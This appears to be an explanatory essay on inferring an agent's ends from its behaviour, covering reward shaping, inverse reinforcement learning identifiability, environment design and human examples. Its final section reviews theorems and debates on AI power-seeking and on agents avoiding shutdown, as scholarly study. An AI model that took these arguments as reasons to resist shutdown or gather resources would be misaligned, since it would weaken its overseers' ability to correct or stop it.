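Reward C comes from a general method. People who train reinforcement learning agents often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, but a poorly designed one can backfire. If the agent got 4 every time it picked up the key, it could earn reward forever by dropping the key and picking it up again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards safely. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives rewards for progress and takes them back later. The trainer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states in which the agent has finished. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new reward is

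$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

To see why this leaves the best behaviour unchanged, take any path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$ on which the agent finishes at $s_T$, and add up the extra rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the last potential is zero. Only the starting state's potential remains, so shaping changes the value of every path from that state by the same amount, and the best path is still the best. If the agent never finishes, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and the argument still works.

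Reward C is reward A plus shaping from a potential that is 4 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The example has no discounting, so picking up the key adds 4, carrying it adds nothing, and finishing subtracts 4, which sums to zero. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, picking it up would add 3.6, each step of carrying it would subtract 0.4, and finishing would subtract 4. The discounted sum of these changes would also be zero.

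The proof doesn't depend on the layout of the corridor, so shaping is safe in any environment. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than shaping or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number can alter the best behaviour in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the trainer already knows something about how the environment works.

### Does C make the key an end?

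Along the walk, B and C give the same rewards, 4 at the key and a net 6 at the chest. They differ only for an agent that picks up the key and goes no further, which keeps the 4 under B but loses it under C.

This difference would matter in other environments. If the chest were already open, an agent with reward B might still go out of its way for the key, while agents with A or C would ignore it. A perfect planner would act the same under A and C in every environment.

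Amin and Singh draw a similar line. They call an ambiguity experimental if another environment could resolve it, and representational if two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment. In their view, representational differences are superficial, like the difference between counting in dollars and in cents. Their own examples are multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant to every state. (The constant needs care. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes, it is harmless only if the agent can't change how long the episode lasts. Add 2 to every step in the corridor, and the agent would do better to pace up and down for ever than to finish.)

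I think the key is not an end under C, because the agent would gain 4 from a key that led to nothing else and then lose 4, so it would have no reason to want the key. I think this holds even if rewards stand for feelings. A person could feel pleasure on finding a key and an equal pang on giving it up, and reward A would leave both out. These feelings are part of her experience, but they don't affect what she is after, because they never give her a reason to choose differently.

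So an observer can't identify someone's ends by looking for the positive numbers in a reward function. C puts a 4 on the key, and an observer who noticed it but missed the repayment would mistake the key for an end.

### What mistakes add

A perfect planner never stops at the key under A or B, so the observer can't tell how close it came to stopping. An agent that follows the softmax rule sometimes stops, and how often depends on how much it loses by stopping. At the start, it would lose 5 under any of the three rewards. Once it has the key, it would lose 7 under A or C but only 3 under B. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the agent can only go on or stop.

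| Where the agent might give up | Chance under A | Chance under B | Chance under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| On picking up the key | 0.09% | 4.7% | 0.09% |

In a thousand walks that reached the key, the agent would stop there about 47 times under B and about once under A. The observer can tell A from B without knowing $\beta$. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same probabilities, so the observer can't determine the overall scale of the rewards. But under A the agent stops less often at the key than at the start, and under B it stops more often at the key, because it already has its reward of 4.

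C still looks exactly like A because softmax choices depend only on the differences in value between the actions available in a state, and shaping shifts all those values by the same amount (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe everything that such choices leave open. They use a close relative of the softmax model from the kitchen, in which the agent gets a small bonus for varying its choices. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

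$$r(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. It is the value the agent expects from that state onwards, and the choices put no limit on it. In a maze with 136 squares and five actions in each, the reward function has 680 numbers. The agent's choices supply 544 independent facts about them, which leaves 136 numbers free, one for each square.

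An observer could set $v$ to zero everywhere. The reward for an action would then reflect only how often the agent takes it. The agent would like stepping forward, picking up the key and opening the chest, each for its own sake, and would never look ahead. This explanation fits the choices as well as any other, even though it is an absurd account of someone fetching a key. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume such a short-sighted agent. They see separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field.

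The evidence from mistakes is also fragile, because it depends on the agent's mistakes following the model's softmax rule, and habits like the commuter's don't follow it.

### What other kinds of evidence leave open

Besides watching what people choose, a learner can ask them to compare two courses of action or to score one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function a learner couldn't detect from each kind of evidence, even with unlimited data. The table applies some of the paper's results to the corridor. It leaves out rewards for events that can't happen or that the agent can't reach, which the evidence often doesn't determine either.

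| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What stays open | B or A? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner's choices | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| A softmax agent's choices | Shaping, and how reward divides between chance outcomes | Can tell | Can't tell |
| Exact scores for whole walks | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start | Can tell | Can't tell |
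| Noisy comparisons of whole walks | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point | Can tell | Can't tell |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of walks | Nothing about events that can happen | Can tell | Can tell |

Chance outcomes create another confusion between means and ends. Suppose the chest contains gold half the time, and the agent can't know in advance when it will. A reward of 10 for opening the chest and a reward of 20 for finding gold both average 10 per opening, so they lead to the same choices. The observer can't tell whether the agent wants the chest open or wants the gold, no matter how many walks they watch.

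Only comparisons between parts of walks separate C from A. The stretch from the start to picking up the key is worth −2 under A and 2 under C, so someone with reward A would rather do nothing, while someone with reward C would prefer the stretch. But to make this comparison properly, a person has to ignore whatever the key might do for her afterwards. Many people would think of the chest anyway and end up comparing whole walks. I wouldn't put much weight on their answers unless I knew how they had understood the question.

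Skalse and colleagues also ask when an ambiguity matters. A machine that only has to repeat the walk in the same corridor can use A, B or C, because all three lead to the same walk. The choice between A and B matters when the machine has to act somewhere else.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

These limits extend to more settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that noisy choices don't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions in much more general environments, including ones with continuous states and actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that in two-player games it can be impossible to recover the exact reward from one fixed pair of policies. Its goal is instead a reward that roughly preserves how the players respond to each other.

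*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can receive demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With only five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one shows that a path beats many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. But the paper proves that even with unlimited feedback, some rewards can't be told apart if the environment lacks the right contrasts. For example, if the agent couldn't stop between the key and the chest, every walk would include both or neither, and no comparison of walks would show how the 10 is divided between them.

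Economists encountered the same problem earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of sequential choice is mathematically the same as the noisy model in inverse reinforcement learning. Kang traces the result on what choices can identify to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Magnac and Thesmar solve the problem by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. In the corridor, an observer might assume that the reward for stopping is always 0. This would rule out C, which gives a reward of −4 for stopping with the key, but the agent's choices provide no evidence for the assumption.

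*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead favours rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. This would favour A over C, since A rewards only one event. Assuming a simple reward is reasonable for an agent with few ends, but less reasonable for someone who enjoys most of the steps, like the woman who likes her walk to the office.

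## Changing the environment to separate ends from means

A woman makes coffee at home on Monday. On Tuesday the milk has run out, so she goes to a café. On Wednesday the café is shut, so she calls on a neighbour. She does something different each day but always ends up with coffee, so coffee is probably what she wants. Heider (1958) called this cue equifinality in *The psychology of interpersonal relations*, a study of how people make sense of one another in everyday life.

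Objects can show the same pattern without wanting anything. *Equifinality* gives the example of a marble in a round-bottomed bowl, which settles at the lowest point wherever someone drops it. But a dent in the side of the bowl could trap the marble, while the woman finds a way round a closed café. The evidence for a goal is therefore stronger if the agent reaches the same end despite obstacles, as well as from different starting places.

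The woman also ends up holding a cup every day. Equifinality can't show whether she wants the cup for its own sake, because all three routes to coffee involve one. For that, an observer needs to see her when she can get coffee without a cup, or a cup without coffee. (In the maze experiment with several starting points, people could infer a stop only because the destination didn't require it.)

### Leaving the chest open

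The agent in the corridor always fetched the key and then opened the chest, whether it had reward A (10 for the chest), reward B (6 for the chest and 4 for the key) or reward C (10 for the chest and 4 for the key, with the 4 subtracted later). Starting the agent somewhere else wouldn't help much to tell these rewards apart, because it would still need the key to open the chest.

Now suppose someone leaves the chest open and builds a new passage, so that the chest is three steps from the start. The key is still two steps from the start and three from the chest.

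| What the agent does | Worth under A | Worth under B | Worth under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the chest | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Fetches the key, then goes to the chest | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with reward A or C now ignores the key, while an agent with reward B still fetches it, so one walk is enough to tell B from the other two.

The walk doesn't show exactly how much the agent values the key. Fetching it adds two steps, so the agent fetches it if the key is worth more than 2. To find the value, the observer can change the length of the detour or charge a toll. An agent with reward B would refuse to give up 5 for the key, then agree to give up 2.5, agree to 3.75 and refuse 4.375. These four trials show that the key is worth between 3.75 and 4.375 to the agent.

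Opening the chest is one of several ways to separate a means from an end.

| Change | In the corridor | Under A or C, the agent | Under B, the agent | It fetches the key if the key is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the link | The chest is open, three steps away | Goes straight to the chest | Fetches the key first | 2 |
| Supply the end free | The agent gets the reward for the chest before it sets out | Stays where it is | Fetches the key | 2 |
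| Offer a cheaper means | A crowbar opens the chest, on a route of four steps | Uses the crowbar | Uses the key | 1 |
| Make the means useless | The chest has a new lock that the key doesn't fit | Stays where it is | Fetches the key | 2 |

Offering the agent a slightly easier way to reach the end gives the most sensitive test, because the agent only has to make a little extra effort to show that it likes the key. If the agent gets the end without effort or can't reach it at all, it has to like the key enough to make a trip just for it. In the same way, the woman who enjoyed her walk to the office liked it enough to turn down a lift, but not enough to go out when the office was closed.

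None of these changes separates A from C.

### How many environments does it take?

Amin and Singh worked out how much an observer could learn with complete control over the environment. They assume the agent plans perfectly. The observer can connect any place to any other and see what the agent would do from each one.

The observer first pairs up the places and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other place in the pair. This eliminates half the candidates for the agent's favourite place, and repeating it leaves only one. The observer finds the least favourite place in the same way. At each remaining place, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the least favourite place with probability $\alpha$ and to the favourite otherwise. The observer adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that place falls between the least favourite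 and the favourite.

The number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of places and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy. In a maze with 136 squares, about 22 environments would be enough to place every square to within a hundredth on a scale from worst to best.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the observer a different kind of control, the ability to add known rewards to a person's tasks. The person might get coffee, drive to work and talk to colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but she cares about her health, finances and moral principles throughout. The added rewards work much like the toll on the key, and the observer sees when they change her mind. The observer can test every state at once, so the number of tasks needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

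The guarantee is weaker if the observer can't choose the tasks. Someone who only faces locked chests will never reveal whether she wants the key for its own sake. A machine could still copy her successfully until it came across an open chest. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on how many serious mistakes such a machine would make if the person showed it the right behaviour after each one.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could rearrange an environment at will, so they also tested a method that picks, from a limited set, the environment sure to rule out the most rewards. In their test, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, one worth 10 and five worth 1. After 25 mazes, the method's largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5. An error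 near 1 is enough to miss one of the smaller rewards completely, so choosing environments carefully matters most for finding an agent's minor ends.

### When two environments are enough

Two environments can be enough if the agent follows the softmax rule, because its mistakes also carry information.

In one environment, an observer can always explain a softmax agent by supposing that it likes each step for its own sake and never looks ahead. An agent like that would act the same way in every layout, so it would be as likely as before to fetch the key once the chest was open. If the real agent stops fetching the key, the observer can reject this explanation. (If it carries on, that could still be a habit.)

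Cao and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let the two environments have transition probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. A wrong reward fits the agent's choices in both only if it differs from the right one by an amount that can be written in two ways at once, for every state $s$ and action $a$:

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')\;=\;v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

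They call the pair "value-distinguishing" if this is possible only when $v_1$ or $v_2$ is the same in every state. The two sets of choices then identify the reward up to a constant added everywhere. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it one way in the first and another way in the second can give the same result.

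Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent condition that is easier to check. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, and one transition matrix for each action in each environment, it is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P_1^{(1)} & I-\gamma_2P_2^{(1)}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P_1^{(m)} & I-\gamma_2P_2^{(m)}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

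The rank counts how many independent facts the two environments provide about the agent's values in them. There are $2n$ unknown values, and no amount of watching can determine the constant, so the highest possible rank is $2n-1$. In a maze with 136 squares and five actions, the matrix has 680 rows and 272 columns, and the observer needs a rank of 271.

The environments can be quite similar. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues found it was enough either to change how often the agent's moves went astray or to keep the grid the same and watch two agents with different discount factors. A means is only worth having for what comes later, so the more impatient agent cares less about it, while both agents care equally about something they enjoy now. The second method works only if the two agents want the same things, which is hard to assume about two people. Rolland and colleagues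 suggest watching one person adapt as her environment changes.

The method can be impractical even when the two environments pass the test. If they are nearly alike, a small error in estimating the agent's choices can produce a large error in the inferred reward, as Cao and colleagues warn. Rolland and colleagues derive how accurately an observer has to know the transition probabilities to trust the rank.

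Some ends stay hidden no matter how many environments an observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify the reward if the state includes something that follows its own course, like the weather. A woman may love sunshine for its own sake, but she can't make the sun come out, so adding a bonus for sunny days to her reward wouldn't change anything she does. This matters less if the observer only wants to predict behaviour. In a simulated grid with wind, the reward was never identifiable, but four environments were enough to work out the best behaviour under any other pattern of wind.

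### Rewards that depend on what happens next

These results hold only for rewards that depend on the agent's state, or on its state and action, and not on the state that follows. Without that restriction, they would conflict with the proof that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, because two environments that can identify the reward should also separate A from C.

If an agent that reaches for the key always gets it, an observer could describe the extra 4 in reward C as a bonus for reaching. Now suppose the key is greased, so that the agent drops it half the time. If the bonus is for reaching, the agent gets the 4 even when it drops the key, and never loses it later. It would keep reaching for the key just to collect the bonus. An agent with reward A would never do this, so the observer can tell the two agents apart.

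But if C gives the 4 only when the agent ends up with the key, the agent always has to give it back. The rewards cancel however slippery the key is, so changing the environment can't separate A from C. Cao and colleagues point out that the two descriptions of the reward differ only when the environment changes, because in a single environment an observer can average over what might happen next.

People often want outcomes, such as having a cup, rather than actions, such as reaching for one, so it seems wrong to exclude rewards that depend on what happens next. An observer who allows such rewards can't rule out C, but this hardly matters because the key isn't an end under C.

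(The exception is an agent with a different discount factor from the one that C was built for. If C pays 4 now and takes back 4 later, an impatient agent comes out ahead and may go out of its way for the key, as some people do for a loan.)

Changing the environment also distinguishes an agent that wants the chest open from one that wants the gold, which the chest contains half the time. Suppose we put gold in only one chest out of ten and tell the agent. If it values gold at 20, opening the chest is now worth 2 on average, too little to justify a walk of five steps. An agent that values an open chest itself at 10 will still go.

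### Choosing the most useful environment

An observer with time for only a few trials has to decide which ones to run. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picking the environment where the observer's uncertainty would do the most damage. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a sample of rewards that fit the behaviour so far, with the more probable ones appearing more often.
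2. For each available environment, find the plan that does best on average across those rewards, and work out how much it loses compared with knowing the true reward.
3. Watch the agent in the environment where that loss is largest, and update the probabilities.

If $V^*_{R,T}$ is the most that an agent with reward $R$ can get in environment $T$, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is what it gets by following plan $\pi$, the method chooses

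$$\arg\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

Suppose the observer thinks A and B are equally likely. With the chest locked, the same walk is best under both, so not knowing which is right causes no loss. With the chest open, fetching the key loses 2 under A and skipping it loses 2 under B, so the average loss is 1 either way. The method would therefore select the layout with the chest open. It would never select a trial just to separate A from C, because confusing them causes no loss in any layout.

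In one test, an agent went to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava, and the method could add obstacles to the maze. After three mazes, the method had found all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, and some had no way through.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested learners on four simulated control tasks. They gave each learner 50 demonstrations, then measured how well it did in new environments. A score of 100 means doing as well as the demonstrator, and 0 means acting at random.

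| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the behaviour directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments usually beat learning from one, but choosing them carefully improved on random choice in only two of the four tasks. In Swimmer, where changes in gravity and body shape made little difference to what worked, copying the demonstrator was better than inferring a reward.

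Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a guarantee that the 2022 method lacks. Their learner first cycles through every environment until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices. It then picks whichever environment should give the most information about the most uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that the loss from using the estimated reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method matched others with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

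The guarantee assumes that the observer already has a list of features the agent might care about and knows how reliably the agent picks its best action. If "has the key" isn't on the list, opening the chest won't help, because the observer can't conclude that the agent likes keys. An error about the agent's reliability adds to the loss but doesn't make the method fail.

### When the agent is a person

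These methods suit a laboratory where an experimenter can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a road. It is much harder to separate a person's means from their ends. An experimenter could test whether a man values his job for more than the salary by paying him the salary whether or not he works, but that is expensive. Testing whether he values his friends for more than their help could involve making their help useless to him, which would be wrong.

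The person also has to know that the link is broken. Suppose an agent with reward A suspects that the open chest may be locked. If it goes straight to the chest and finds it locked, it has to walk to the key and back, and ends up with 1 instead of 7. Fetching the key first guarantees 5, so the agent will do that if it thinks the chance of a locked chest is more than one in three. The observer would then mistake its caution for valuing the key for its own sake. People have good reason to be cautious, since a chest that is open today may be locked tomorrow. The devaluation tests for habits depend on the same kind of knowledge.

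All of the methods for several environments described so far also assume that the agent wants the same things in each. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this assumption by letting rewards change over time, as when an agent explores a grid until it gets thirsty and then heads for water. But changing the environment may itself change what someone wants. A climber may refuse a helicopter ride to the summit, which suggests that she values the climb. Yet she may have no interest in the same climb on a mountain whose top is closed off. She seems to value climbing for itself, but only when it leads to a summit. An observer who adds a fixed reward for the climb to a separate one for the summit will therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

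### Windfalls, retirement and illness

Often the observer has to wait for the environment to change on its own. With enough data, this can work well for small choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned what drivers and other travellers care about from 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps. Trips differ in their traffic, hills and scenery, so the data can show how far out of their way people will go for a nicer road.

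For larger questions, the necessary change may never have happened. Denmark has long taxed new cars at a high and nearly constant rate, so past behaviour alone couldn't show how Danes would respond to a much lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated people's preferences under the high tax and calculated what they would do under other tax rates. The results depend on the model's assumptions about preferences as well as on what people did.

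A windfall gives people money without their having to work for it, which can help show whether they were working only for the pay. Suppose a teacher wins enough money never to need a salary again. If she keeps teaching, she probably gets something from it besides pay, though it could be her pupils, her colleagues or the structure of her week. If she stops, she may still have enjoyed teaching, but not enough to do it when she doesn't need the pay. A lottery is fairly close to an experiment because it picks winners at random from the tickets. An inheritance is a worse test because grief may also affect her decision.

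Retirement removes salary as a reason for what someone does. A retired accountant who still reads about tax law isn't doing it for the pay. However, people often choose when to retire, and those who have lost interest in their work may retire earlier. If so, comparing retired accountants with working ones would make accountancy look less enjoyable than most accountants find it.

Illness or injury can make a means useless or much harder to use. A runner with a damaged knee who happily takes up swimming was probably running for the exercise, while one who swims but hates it may have loved running itself. But illness and injury also affect people's energy and mood, and sometimes their view of what matters, so the runner's later choices may reflect new ends.

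Even a clear case shows little about how strong a preference is. In the corridor, the observer could keep changing what it takes to get the key, but most people retire only once, so the teacher's decision shows whether she prefers teaching to the free time, not by how much.

### Asking people to imagine it

It is easier to ask the teacher whether she would go on teaching if she didn't need the money. This applies Aristotle's test directly, and the observer can repeat the question with different sums. Asking can also reveal ends that never affect behaviour, since the woman who loves sunshine can say that she does.

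Her answer is evidence of what she thinks she would do, and she may be wrong. She may find it hard to imagine not worrying about money, just as someone comparing parts of a walk may be unable to forget about the chest. She may also want to sound dedicated. An observer can look for such errors by asking people before a windfall what they would do and then seeing what they do after it, but this works only for situations that eventually happen to someone.

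Some means are never separated from their ends. People have to be awake to do almost anything they care about, so no windfall or illness will show whether they would want to be awake if it led to nothing else. They may have an opinion about this, but observers have no behaviour to check it against.

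## Why seeking money, power or safety says little about final goals

People need to be awake to pursue almost any goal, and they need money, health and knowledge for nearly as many. Suppose a woman puts £300 into a savings account every month. She may want to buy a house, sail round the world or leave something to her nephew, and her bank statements would look the same in each case.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some subgoals would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent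 agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these convergent instrumental subgoals includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom wanted to predict a machine's actions without knowing its goals. An observer trying to infer an agent's goals from its actions has the reverse problem. The easier an action is to predict without knowing the agent's goals, the less the observer learns about those goals by seeing it.

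### How little a saver reveals

By Bayes' rule, seeing an action multiplies the odds between two final goals by the ratio of the action's probabilities under each. Suppose the woman is between 90% and 95% likely to save this month under every final goal on the observer's list. Seeing her save changes the odds between any two goals by a factor of at most 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the observer started with even odds between the house and the voyage, the odds are now at most about 51 to 49.

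Next she pays for a course in ocean navigation. Suppose someone who wants to sail round the world is 60% likely to do this, and someone who wants a house is 5% likely to. The purchase then multiplies the odds in favour of the voyage by 12, raising its probability from 50% to 92%. It would take 46 months of saving to provide as much evidence, even if she decided afresh each month and the voyage always had the higher figure for saving. If she set up a standing order, all those months reflect only one decision.

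A month in which she doesn't save is more informative. Its probability is between 5% and 10%, so it can change the odds by a factor of 2.

Social psychologists have long had a similar rule that observers shouldn't use someone's character to explain what the situation already explains. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) traces this rule to Jones and Davis (1965) and illustrates it with a balloon that rises on a windy day, which may or may not contain helium.

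Saving is evidence against a few final goals. Someone who expects to die next week, or who wants only to live without possessions, probably won't save. So the woman probably has some plans for the future. But her saving does almost nothing to show whether she wants money for its own sake.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that people with very different final goals are about equally likely to save. Researchers debating the goals of machines have tested that assumption more carefully than anyone has for people.

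### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of convergence for agents that plan perfectly. They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over the reward functions $R$ it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

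$V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect, $R(s)$ is the reward for its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

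On one of their maps, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that offers everything the left one does and more. If a reward function makes the left room best, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes the right room best. So for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour going right as favour going left.

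A similar argument applies to shutdown for agents that care about their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters, because the map has four states where an agent can stay for good and shutdown is only one of them. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

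Suppose every arrangement is equally likely at first, and exactly three-quarters of them favour avoiding shutdown. Seeing the agent avoid shutdown rules out the other quarter. Each remaining arrangement becomes a third more likely, but the odds between any two of them stay the same. If we saw the agent shut down instead, each arrangement still possible would become four times as likely. With the Pac-Man figure, seeing the agent survive would raise the probability of each remaining reward function by about one part in a million, while seeing it die immediately would raise the probability of each one that fits that outcome a millionfold.

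The original theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that sees everything and plans perfectly, and an environment with the right symmetry. Turner and Tadepalli extended the approach to agents that plan imperfectly or learn. Neither result is about money, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the method of counting arrangements of an agent's values. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most arrangements now favour going to Dreamland. But a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, so the count reflects how the modeller divided up the options. Thorstad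 adds that an agent acts on the values it actually has. If a man helps an old woman across the road, it isn't luck that he didn't rob her, even if many rearrangements of his values would favour robbery.

Turner and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection, noting that designers try to choose good rewards and that some arrangements may be more likely than others. The objection is serious for anyone predicting what a machine will do. It matters less to someone watching a person save money, because the observer can use a list of goals that people actually have, and most of those goals require being alive and having some money.

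### Useful to have, but not worth getting

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their ends, but few of them try to get it, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

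If what a person must give up to seek money depends on what else they want, people with some final goals will be more likely to seek it than people with others. This makes convergence less useful for predicting behaviour, but it makes the behaviour better evidence of final goals. Working eighty-hour weeks for a fortune reveals more about a person's final goals than saving £300 a month.

Gallow also looked at what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options. That probability is an average over all possible desires, so the agent's choice can still reveal something about which desires it has. If half of the possible desires would lead it to seek wealth and half would lead it not to, seeing it seek wealth rules out the second half.

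Gallow did find that such agents are biased towards options that leave less to chance, often towards keeping their present desires, and towards options that lead to more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. To illustrate the third, suppose an agent can have one of five prizes, offered on successive days. The first is the best only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait.

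But a bias towards more choices can favour the less safe option. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it gets the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because it leads to more possible choices.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original idea. It treats power as the range of outcomes, or chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died.

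Most real choices involve giving something up, though, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover all such choices. In one of his examples, an agent can choose between two kinds of control over a lottery with four possible outcomes. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows how much two agents would value each kind of control if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

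| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome but one | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first agent wants protection, and the second wants a better chance of reaching its one good outcome. Both seek power, but the kind they choose shows how many outcomes would satisfy them. Similarly, a man who spends £5,000 on insurance probably has different concerns from one who invests it in a risky business.

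Tarsney expects convergence to predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt almost anyone whose goals it could serve. It predicts less in a world of many rivals, where power is risky to pursue and rules out things like a quiet private life. People live in a world of many rivals, so someone who gives up a quiet life for high office reveals a good deal about what they want.

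### What kind of saver?

The woman's monthly deposits say little about her ends, but how she saves can say more. The table compares three of them.

| Detail | She wants a house | She wants a secure old age | She wants money for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much she saves | About the price of a deposit | Her expected costs and a margin | As much as she can |
| Where she keeps it | Somewhere she can reach soon | A pension she can't touch for decades | Wherever it grows fastest |
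| What she gives up | Perhaps a lot, for a few years | A moderate amount, for decades | Perhaps a lot, with no end in sight |
| When she stops | When she buys the house | When she retires | She doesn't |

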